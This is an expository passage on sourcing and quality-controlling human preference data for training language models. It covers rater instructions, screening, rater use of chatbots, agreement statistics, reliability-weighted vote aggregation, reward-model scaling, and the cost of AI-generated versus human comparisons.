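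A supplier's security and ties to other companies also matter, because its staff learn what a developer is trying to improve. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale AI after Scale's deal with Meta, though OpenAI had reportedly begun withdrawing months earlier. Meta suspended its work with Mercor over a security incident in 2026.

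The developer and the supplier then agree on instructions and a schedule. Developers have to book raters for mathematics and programming weeks ahead, and they can't easily postpone if the model isn't ready. This is awkward when the comparisons have to be on-policy, because by the day the contract starts the developer needs a working model for raters to judge and a training system ready to take in their choices.

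The number of comparisons a developer can buy for $500,000 depends mostly on who does the rating. Suppose the supplier passes two-thirds of the money to raters, as Mercor does, and each comparison takes seven minutes, as it did for the long answers that CH-Wang and colleagues studied. The developer would get about 57,000 comparisons from raters paid $50 an hour, or about 17,000 from the physicists paid $170. Having a second person judge every pair would halve these numbers.

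The supplier delivers in weekly batches. The developer uses the first weeks for calibration, examining the early judgments to find where raters have understood the task differently from its own researchers, and narrowing the instructions. Lambert expects teams to discard a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. If a team discarded all of the first week's batch and half of the second's, it would lose a quarter of the purchase, and each remaining comparison would cost a third more.

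By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. An inexperienced team may see no improvement and still have to accept the remaining deliveries, while raters compare outputs from a model the team no longer trusts. Large developers repeat the cycle many times. Meta's Llama 2 team, for example, collected its preference data in 14 stages. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference datasets that they never used in a final model.

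### What raters are told

Lambert describes the instructions as intricate documents that cover details, corner cases and priorities. The priorities are especially important in comparisons, because one output is often more helpful while the other is more accurate, and a rater has to know which quality to prioritize.

OpenAI's published instructions for InstructGPT raters show how a document can settle such conflicts. Raters had to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and the instructions explained each term with examples. For instance, a helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful summary adds no details that are missing from the original text. For most tasks, raters were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could reverse that order if one output was much more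 helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

Those rules applied to the final evaluation. For the training data, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first, so raters judged the finished model by a different order of priorities from the one used to train it.

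The more recent instructions in Cox's report tell contractors to read a ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and only then rate and criticise the responses. If two raters prefer different responses, anyone checking the work can use the summaries to see whether the raters disagreed about quality or read the request differently. The instructions also tell contractors to skip tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information.

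One of the guides describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors on the same project also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. Unless raters have examples of where warmth becomes flattery, each will set the boundary in a different place, and the reward model will learn a blend of their guesses.

### Catching careless and inaccurate raters

Companies begin checking raters before the first task. OpenAI selected the InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about sensitive text and about the ranking of outputs, aiming for roughly 75% agreement. Mercor has an AI system interview applicants on camera, then requires a background check and monitoring software. Prolific verifies identities and runs more than 50 screening checks, according to its chief executive, Bradley. Such measures make it harder to hold several accounts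 or rent one out, but they can't show that a genuine, qualified person will work carefully.

Attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree" for a particular item, are meant to catch people who aren't reading. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) points out that chatbots pass these checks at least as well as people do. Buyers can also show a rater the same pair twice, and swapping the positions of the two outputs the second time exposes anyone who always clicks on the left. Repeated pairs only test consistency, so a rater who misunderstands the task can still pass by making the same mistake each time.

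To measure accuracy, a developer needs questions with a reference label, which is an answer that someone has established with extra care. It mixes these questions in among ordinary tasks so that raters can't tell which ones count. Each test gives only a little evidence, though, because good raters make mistakes and poor ones are often right. If a rater is correct with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent questions, the chance of reaching a pass mark of $k$ is

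$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

Suppose a developer wants to keep raters who are 90% accurate and drop those who are 75% accurate.

| Hidden test questions | Pass mark | 90% accurate raters who fail | 75% accurate raters who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 26% | 24% |
| 40 | 34 | 10% | 10% |
| 70 | 59 | 4% | 4% |

A ten-question test would reject a quarter of the good raters and pass a quarter of the weak ones. Bringing both error rates below 5% takes about 70 questions. If one task in twenty is a hidden test question, a rater has to complete 1,400 tasks to answer 70 of them. At seven minutes per task, that is 163 hours, or about four of the six weeks in Lambert's example.

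Developers can decide sooner by keeping a running score, a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. A correct answer is 1.2 times as likely from the better rater, so it adds the natural logarithm of 1.2, or 0.18. A wrong answer is 2.5 times as likely from the weaker rater, so it subtracts 0.92. The rater passes at +2.94 and fails at −2.94, which keeps both error rates near 5%. A rater can pass after as few as 17 questions, if every answer is correct, or fail after four, if every answer is wrong. The decision takes roughly 30 to 40 questions on average, about half as many as the fixed test.

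The choice of test questions also limits what developers can learn about raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used four test questions taken from examples on which earlier raters had agreed very strongly. Four questions can catch people who answer at random, since someone guessing between two options would get all four right only one time in sixteen, but a rater who is 75% accurate would do so about one time in three. Performance on easy questions is also weak evidence of performance on hard ones, where a developer most needs to know whom to trust. For matters of taste there may be no correct label, and developers have to study how raters disagree instead.

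A second person can check work that has no stored answer. On the OpenAI projects that Cox investigated, some contractors review others' submissions. This costs more than automatic scoring, and the reviewer can make the same mistakes as the first rater.

Poor screening can cost more than it saves. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers asked people to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. They had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English. The researchers also calculated that crowdworkers were cheaper per correct answer, at $59.82 per 100. But that is less than the $93.33 for 100 usable examples, so it can't include the pay of everyone whose work they discarded.

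### How working conditions cause errors

A capable rater can still do poor work when short of time. Several of the more than 30 workers Dzieza interviewed described projects where tasks became harder while time limits and pay fell. One retail specialist had to invent requests that would defeat a chatbot, and her limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. A former television writer used software that recorded his activity to the second. He read the instructions with the timer off to look faster, and he finished slow tasks without pay.

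Time records are misleading when raters hide some of their hours to meet a time limit. A project manager who sees most raters finish within the limit may think it is reasonable and lower it again. Very fast work can also be a sign of cheating, so a reviewer may suspect a rater who underreported hours to keep up.

Work often arrives with little notice. On one project, managers announced tasks half an hour ahead, and people dropped whatever they were doing to claim them before they ran out. Dzieza quotes workers who didn't know how long a batch would last and exchanged tips for staying awake. Projects can end just as suddenly. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* (November 2025) reports that Mercor ended a large Meta project and that contractors who lost their places were then offered similar work at lower pay. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers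 Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reports that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning the same year. A developer that needs raters again after such cuts may have to calibrate new ones.

Raters told Dzieza that they usually didn't know who the client was or what a project was for, and contracts could forbid them to discuss the work even with colleagues. Developers have commercial reasons for secrecy, but a rater who knew that a model was meant to teach children, for example, could settle many cases that the instructions didn't cover.

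Some raters also have to judge subjects they don't understand. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that new rules barred contractors on Google's Gemini from skipping prompts that needed specialist knowledge. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying they lacked the expertise. Unless someone then removes or discounts those ratings, a guess about medicine counts as much in training as a doctor's opinion.

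These accounts explain how bad conditions can lead to bad judgments, but they come from interviews and don't measure how many judgments are wrong. In May 2023 a worker at the data company Appen warned the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's Bard chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous". The worker had direct experience but was making a prediction, and no published test has compared the same raters with and without time pressure.

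A few raters do bad work deliberately. One contractor told Cox that they chose outputs at random or picked the worst one, and wondered whether it made any difference among hundreds of other raters. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough answer. If 73% of careful raters prefer the first of two outputs, the gap between the outputs' scores is 1. If a tenth of all raters choose at random, the observed share falls to about 71% and the gap to 0.88. If that tenth always picks the output they think is worse, the share falls to 68% and the gap to 0.77. The better output still scores higher in both cases, so a few such raters in a large pool do limited harm. They do much more harm in a narrow specialism, where one person may supply most of the judgments.

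### Raters who ask a chatbot

Dzieza reports that data companies strictly forbid raters to use AI on their own initiative. Developers train on AI feedback, and some give raters approved AI tools, but in those cases the developers choose the model and can test it. A rater who secretly copies a chatbot's opinion sells AI feedback as human judgment. This copying can also keep a second review from catching errors, because two people who consult the same chatbot may agree on the same mistake.

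The first widely cited measurement of crowd workers' use of language models dates from 2023. *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* describes how researchers at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne had 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarise medical abstracts. Using a classifier and keystroke records, the researchers estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is tedious work that a chatbot does easily, so the task may have produced an unusually high rate.

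Later work found large differences between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy while recording what they typed and pasted. Suspected AI use was below 10% on Prolific and above 80% on Mechanical Turk. The researchers suspected none in a group of 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked to avoid AI. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered data quality. These figures are estimates based on behaviour, because the researchers could not confirm which answers came from a chatbot.

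The newest figures come from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with their 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to 1.00% of the submissions, and that share did not detectably rise over time. Most workers (68%) had used it on a study at least once, but 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The count excludes other chatbots, which most of the workers also used, and includes help that a study may have allowed.

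The problem therefore appears small at present for research on Prolific, but several of the findings are less reassuring for AI training. Assistance was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and much expert rating work is of this kind. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, while Prolific's detector for AI-written answers examines only free text. A rater who compared two responses by submitting a chatbot's choice would leave no text for such a detector to examine. Researchers also approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the records showed both a ban on AI and a payment decision.

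Nobody has published a comparable rate for professional contractors. One contractor told Cox that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, and another admitted to using AI and lost the job. The retail specialist in Dzieza's report started using chatbots after her time limit fell, then asked another chatbot to make the result look more human. These cases show that some contractors use AI in paid training work, but they can't be used to estimate what percentage do.

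The reviewers on OpenAI's projects look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very quick completion. Under their instructions, they may not use automatic AI detectors, which are considered unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They must not tell contractors what raised their suspicion, since that would help people hide their AI use. This rule also makes it hard for an honest contractor to answer a false accusation.

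Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies, because a single answer reveals little. In their data, removing the 5% of workers with the most assisted submissions would have cut the rate of such submissions from 1.00% to 0.40%, if the platform could have identified those workers in advance.

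## Measuring disagreement and combining judgments

Many rating tasks have no reference label, but a developer can have several people judge the same outputs and compare their answers. If the raters agree, they probably understood the task the same way, and their combined answer may be more accurate than any single one. But raters can agree by luck or because they make the same mistake, and they can disagree because they want different things from a model.

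### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, is misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two raters check the same 100 outputs for harmful content. Each flags five, but they have only one in common. They agree on 92 of the 100 outputs, even though they mostly disagree about which ones are harmful.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a correction for this, now called Cohen's kappa:

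$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their mix of answers but assigned them at random. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the two raters had agreed on 92 of 100 comparisons and each had chosen each side half the time, kappa would be 0.84.

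Ties cause the same problem. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of where to place advertisements in chatbot answers, points out that two AI judges that often answer "tie" can have high raw agreement without agreeing about particular items. Fleiss's kappa extends the correction for chance agreement to larger groups of raters, and Krippendorff's alpha extends it to data with missing answers. None of these measures has a natural pass mark. Kappa varies with the number of options and how common each one is, and the popular label of "moderate" for values from 0.41 to 0.60 began as two statisticians' personal opinion.

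*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares what a fixed budget buys in human and AI-generated training data. Two members of the research team independently judged 50 pairs of responses for helpfulness and 50 pairs of summaries. The ranges below show the usual 95% margin of error for samples of that size.

| Task | Raw agreement | Range | Cohen's kappa | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
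| Helpfulness | 80% | 67% to 89% | 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.81 |
| Summaries | 60% | 46% to 72% | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.48 |

The raters probably agreed less about summaries, but the true gap could be as small as 3 percentage points or as large as 37. Their agreement on summaries could also be no better than chance. Narrowing the margin on the 80% figure to five points either way would take about 250 pairs. The two raters also worked on the same project, so they may have agreed more than hired strangers would.

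Older preference datasets show similar levels of agreement. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time in 2022, and Banerjee and colleagues cite 63% for the helpfulness data that Anthropic published that year. If each side of a pair won half the time, those rates correspond to kappas of 0.46 and 0.26. Both figures are for the outputs of much weaker models, and raters might agree more or less about the outputs of current ones.

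Agreement rates would show how accurate raters are if every comparison had one right answer and raters made their mistakes independently. Two raters who are each right with probability $p$ would then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For example, 63% agreement would mean each is right about 75% of the time, and 73% agreement would mean about 84%. But raters who tend to make the same mistakes agree more often without being more accurate.

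### Why a majority vote helps less than it should

The simplest way to combine answers is to take the most common one. Suppose five raters judge whether a statement is true, and each is right 75.1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

$$0.751^5 + 5(0.751^4)(0.249) + 10(0.751^3)(0.249^2) \approx 0.90$$

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

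Real raters fall well short of this. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of ways to combine human and AI ratings, 475 Prolific workers who could search the web checked 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. Three trained fact-checkers per sentence provided the reference labels. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. An appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same vote, which is still below 90%. Ties were counted as "inaccurate", which may explain a little of the shortfall. In a later round, more practised workers were right 82.7% of the time individually and 85.8% by majority, with about 3.6 ratings per sentence. Three independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have reached 92% by majority.

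Uneven difficulty can produce a gap of this size. Imagine that half of the sentences are easy and half are hard:

| Sentences | One rater is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 95% | 99.9% |
| Hard half | 55% | 59% |
| All | 75% | 80% |

The average rater is as accurate as before, but combining the raters' votes improves accuracy only a little, because they make almost no mistakes on the easy sentences and are close to guessing on the hard ones.

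The experiment provides some direct evidence for this. The human majority was right only 71.3% of the time on the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence, compared with about 82% on the rest, based on the published figures.

Shared mistakes are worse, because voting reinforces them. If a sentence repeats a popular misconception and only 30% of raters know better, a majority vote of five raters will be right 16% of the time, and a majority vote of a hundred will almost never be right. Raters can also share a mistake because they found the same misleading web page, read the same ambiguous instruction or asked the same chatbot. Jain and colleagues did not measure how much of the shortfall came from shared mistakes and how much from uneven difficulty.

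A developer can check whether raters tend to make the same mistakes by having several people answer questions with reference labels. If the majority does much worse than the formula for independent raters predicts, hiring more raters like them will help little. People with different training or sources of information may help more.

Repeating the vote with new raters cannot replace this test. Ai and colleagues repeatedly split their human data in half at random and estimated from each half how much people liked each of four positions for an advertisement. The two sets of estimates matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. That makes the group's average preference trustworthy, which is what the study needed. In a factual task, though, two halves that shared a misconception would also produce matching estimates.

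### Weighting raters by reliability

A majority vote gives a careful expert and a careless guesser the same influence. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each rater is without any reference labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to comparisons between two outputs, A and B, where raters can also declare a tie. The calculation goes as follows:

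1. Make a provisional guess at the right answer to every comparison, for example from the shares of the vote.
2. Use those guesses to estimate each rater's habits. The result is a small table for each rater, called a confusion matrix, with the probability of each answer the rater might give when the truth is A, B or a tie.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible truth for every comparison.
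4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the probability that the truth for comparison $i$ is $t$ is

$$\gamma_{it} \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common that truth is overall, $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer, and $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$ is the probability that this rater gives that answer when the truth is $t$. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one.

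For a simple example without ties, suppose the current estimates put one rater at 90% accuracy and two others at 60%. The accurate rater chooses A and the other two choose B. A majority vote gives B. If A and B are equally common, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

so the method gives A an 80% chance of being right. When it next updates the tables, the accurate rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer on this comparison and the others get 0.2 each.

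Huang and colleagues applied this method to 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. They scored each rater by averaging the rater's chances of giving the right answer when the truth was A, B or a tie. Most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Some scored below 0.4, mainly because they had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so a developer who dismissed everyone with a low score would lose some good newcomers. The method labelled 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every rater counted equally. The researchers left ties out of the training data.

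They then gave the remaining comparisons more weight in training when reliable raters agreed. With equally reliable raters and the researchers' main settings, a unanimous vote counts about 1.7 times as much as a 3–2 split. For one model trained with DPO, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test judged by an AI model, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the comparisons that raters felt least sure about was enough to raise it to 45.2%, so a developer could get about half the benefit by asking raters how sure they were. The method also improved results on a second dataset that did not identify its raters, where the researchers treated all answers in the same position in the records as one person's work. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing contested comparisons, regardless of who judged them.

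The benefit depends on how much raters differ. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the 1979 method on simulated votes about product labels, with three, five or seven votes per item. The method beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points, but by only 3.0 to 3.5 points when no rater was deliberately wrong. A cruder scheme, which raised a rater's weight after each agreement with the consensus, barely helped because experts and mediocre raters both eventually reached the maximum weight. The simulated raters made independent mistakes, as the method assumes, so results with human raters would probably be worse.

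*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) estimates raters' reliability while training the model. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess, and learns how much guessing to attribute to each rater. This works even when only one person has judged each item, which makes voting impossible. In a test on toxic comments, accuracy was 66.6% for a model trained on majority labels, 70.8% for one trained on all the separate labels, and 73.1% for one trained with the new method. The researchers had deliberately combined the best and worst raters from a large pool, which favours any method that can tell them apart. With trained raters of similar quality, the method brought no gain.

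In the same work, the method estimated a 90% accurate rater's reliability at 0.28 on a set of two-option questions, although it still ranked that rater above the worse ones. Most comparisons between outputs also have two options, so developers should be cautious about interpreting such a score as a percentage of correct answers.

Without reference labels, all these methods estimate raters' reliability largely from whether their answers fit a pattern in everyone's answers. If most raters believe a misconception, the few who know better look unreliable and their answers count for less. Adding some reference labels can anchor the estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to start the calculation, although the "raters" whose reliability it estimated were two AI classifiers.

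### Mistakes and differences in values

Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has one hidden true preference. This is reasonable for a factual question, such as the date of a treaty, but harder to defend when raters judge tone or length. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long.

How much a minority counts depends on the method used to combine votes. Suppose 20% of a large pool prefers blunt answers and 80% prefers gentle ones. A majority of five randomly chosen raters will favour the blunt answer only 6% of the time, so majority voting removes most of the minority's preference before training starts. A reliability method would also treat these raters as inaccurate, which could reduce their influence even on factual questions that they answer well. Keeping every vote preserves the 20% in the data,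 but with a weak drift penalty, the policy can still learn to give the gentle answer almost every time.

Some disagreement clearly reflects more than carelessness. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. Kappa between pairs of them was only 0.31 to 0.41. From one label and explanation, a classifier identified the rater 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With 50 examples from the same rater, it was right 96% of the time. The raters therefore had stable habits, but this does not prove that they held different values, because the classifier could also pick up their writing style and a rater may consistently misread the task.

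In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether an answer expresses a preference at all before combining it with others. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They had no settled opinion but answered anyway. Raters may do the same when asked which of two replies about an unfamiliar moral problem is better. In other cases, they form an opinion on the spot that changes with the wording of the question or the order of the options.

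Developers can look for inconsistent answers by rewording the question and by using the same repeated and swapped pairs that expose careless raters. Consistent raters will pass these checks even if they understand the question differently from one another. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can give the same answers every time and still disagree with each other. They may have the same values, and clearer instructions could remove the disagreement. To find out, the developer has to ask them what they thought the word meant or compare their answers across several related questions.

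Removing inconsistent raters can change the results considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues did so in existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Inconsistent raters may also differ from the rest in age, education or outlook, in which case removing them excludes a point of view as well as noise.

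### Whose judgment counts

Whether a developer should outvote a dissenting rater depends on what the raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out three accounts of their purpose, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

When raters serve as an extension of the designers, they apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for, and the designers may overrule a rater who decides a case differently. When raters serve as a source of evidence, they know something the designers don't, either about the facts or about what a community thinks, so ignoring them would be irrational. When raters serve as an authority, they are entitled to settle a question because they represent the people the system affects, and their decision binds the developer even if the developer thinks it is mistaken.

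| Account | Whom to choose | How to check and combine answers | What to do about a minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' labels; one final label is usually enough | Correct it, or remove raters who differ too often |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Measure agreement; one final label is usually enough | Find out whether it knows something the others don't |
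| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Expect disagreement and keep the shares of the vote | Record it in proportion, reweighting groups if the sample is skewed |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Expect disagreement and use a rule that people can accept as fair | Protect its influence if it would otherwise always lose |

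A high kappa is a good sign under extension, but in a sample meant to represent a divided public, it would be a reason to suspect that the sample is too narrow.

For factual questions about harm, a varied group of raters can matter more than a proportionally representative one. A few raters who have been the target of an insult may recognise it when most don't, and a majority vote would discard the knowledge the developer hired them for.

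Coyne classes InstructGPT as mainly extension. OpenAI's researchers screened contractors for agreement with themselves and wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Anthropic's 2022 work is closer to evidence, because its team let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not screen them by agreement. The main example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 research method that predicts how each rater would vote and lets a developer choose which groups decide, and in what proportions. The method gives the public authority only if someone other than the developer sets those proportions.

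Mixing the accounts can defeat the purpose of each. A company that wants to learn a community's standards should not dismiss raters for disagreeing with its staff. Vague instructions have a similar effect, because one rater will apply company policy, another a personal standard and a third a guess at public opinion, so their votes don't measure the same thing. InstructGPT's contractors faced some of this problem when their instructions left borderline cases to their own preferences. Coyne also warns that a company could present its raters as independent experts or public representatives while keeping control of the outcome, and so appear less responsible for harm than it is.

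He recommends different procedures for different kinds of questions. Designers may set a chatbot's tone, since it is their product. Raters with relevant knowledge should judge whether a dose of medicine is correct, and members of a community should say what that community finds offensive. A representative group should decide how the model handles political controversy.

Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. It is also the hardest case for the authority account, because the question has a factual answer that a representative panel might vote to withhold. Coyne replies that refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy even when the fact is clear. A developer who thinks a model should always state well-established facts will not accept this reply, and no measure of agreement among raters can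 settle the dispute.

The results of separate procedures also have to be combined. If one group finds an output more accurate and another finds it more offensive, someone has to decide how much each judgment counts. Developers who train on a single overall preference already make that decision, usually without stating it. Coyne suggests asking again whether designers, experts or representatives should make the decision, but does not say which.

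## Making a limited number of judgments go further

Raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study judged about 25 sentences an hour, and Jain and colleagues used an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. At that rate, judging a million outputs would take about 218,000 hours, or more than 100 years for one person working full time. It would cost about $2.6 million at $12 an hour, the rate Prolific recommends. Longer outputs take more time. Raters comparing long answers for CH-Wang and colleagues needed seven minutes per pair, so a million pairs would take 117,000 hours even with only one rater for each.

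A training run can quickly produce a million outputs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which the policy generates 2,048 outputs for every 64 choices a rater makes. At 32 outputs per choice, 20,000 choices have to guide the scoring of 640,000 outputs.

Developers use several methods to get more from a limited number of human judgments. They train a reward model to predict what raters would choose, select the pairs whose labels will improve it most, have an AI system do some of the judging, and collect new human labels as the policy changes.

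### How far a few thousand comparisons reach

A reward model can score outputs that nobody has rated. It starts as a copy of a language model, which has already learned a great deal about text, so the comparisons only have to teach it which differences matter to raters. If raters keep preferring summaries with the right names and dates, for example, the reward model can apply that preference to summaries of documents no rater has seen.

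A reward model still needs a minimum number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models of many sizes on different amounts of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the models did hardly better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and the average loss with 2,000 comparisons was 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 four times lowered it only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models needed about the same minimum as smaller ones, although the researchers note that other experiments at OpenAI had contradicted this.

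Beyond that minimum, extra comparisons help less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best true quality each could deliver. That quality grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity rises from 2.63 to 3.03 between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, but only from 3.39 to 3.72 between 100,000 and a million. Similarly, the tallest person in a crowd is usually only slightly shorter than the tallest person in a crowd ten times as large.

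A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the raters in this experiment. The curve kept its shape when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels, so the same shape may hold for human raters, whose labels are also noisy. A developer who already has 100,000 comparisons might gain more from choosing the next ones carefully than from buying many more.

### Choosing which pairs to label

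Suppose a user asks a model whether a remark is positive or negative. A rater who chooses between the outputs "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." gives us almost no information, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" shows which answer the rater thinks is right. Asghari and colleagues found both pairs among sixteen outputs for the same prompt, and their system automatically selects pairs like the second.

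The system adds 100 small scoring networks to a reward model. Each starts from different random weights and predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one output to another. Their predictions tend to be similar for pairs that resemble earlier comparisons and to vary for unfamiliar ones. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 outputs, which form 120 possible pairs, and the rater receives the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most. The system updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices.

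This policy, trained on fewer than 20,000 choices, did as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. Part of the gain came from choosing informative pairs, and part came from continuing to collect choices on the current policy's outputs, whereas the ordinary method collected them all on the starting model's outputs. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but they got that figure by extending the curves well beyond their data.

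A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the choices, so the saving might be smaller with people. The pairs on which the scoring networks disagree most may also be the hardest for people to judge, and people, unlike a simulated rater, can slow down or lose concentration.

Another study, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found almost no benefit from selection. The team trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, using AI judges to label the current policy's outputs. Selected pairs gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random ones, and selecting them made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long.

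The two teams defined an informative pair very differently. Oh and colleagues chose prompts for which the policy's output was most uncertain, then took the pairs with the largest gap in implied score. A large gap often means that the policy already strongly favours one output, so the label is less likely to add information. Their result is good evidence against that selection rule, but weaker evidence against selecting pairs on which predictions disagree.

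Selection did make training more stable for Gemma-2B, a small model, in tests of harmlessness. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, and with two of the judges, average accuracy on standard tests fell by 10 to 12 points, while it hardly changed in the runs with selected pairs. The extra computing for selection might also be worthwhile if each label required an hour of a specialist's time, but it makes little sense when an AI judge can label another random pair for a fraction of a cent.

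### Letting a model do the judging

In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method that used AI feedback to replace a large share of raters' work. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles, the constitution. They gave the model prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, had it criticise and rewrite its answers using one of the principles, and trained it to imitate the rewrites. A model then read pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons of harmlessness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness. Many developers now also give an AI grader a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular kind of task.

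Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI-generated (synthetic) data on equal budgets, using three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) and two tasks (giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts). They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it on the comparisons with DPO.

The human comparisons came from existing datasets. For the synthetic comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the material, including two candidate responses for each example. A larger model then judged each pair 32 times, with the order of the responses shuffled, and the majority judgment became the label. Judging accounted for almost all the cost.

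| | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One human example | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| One synthetic example | 1.0 cent | 1.9 cents |
| What $1,000 buys | 769 human or about 98,000 synthetic examples | 769 human or about 52,000 synthetic examples |
| Human data at $13,000, against the best synthetic result | Ahead for two of the three models | Behind for all three |

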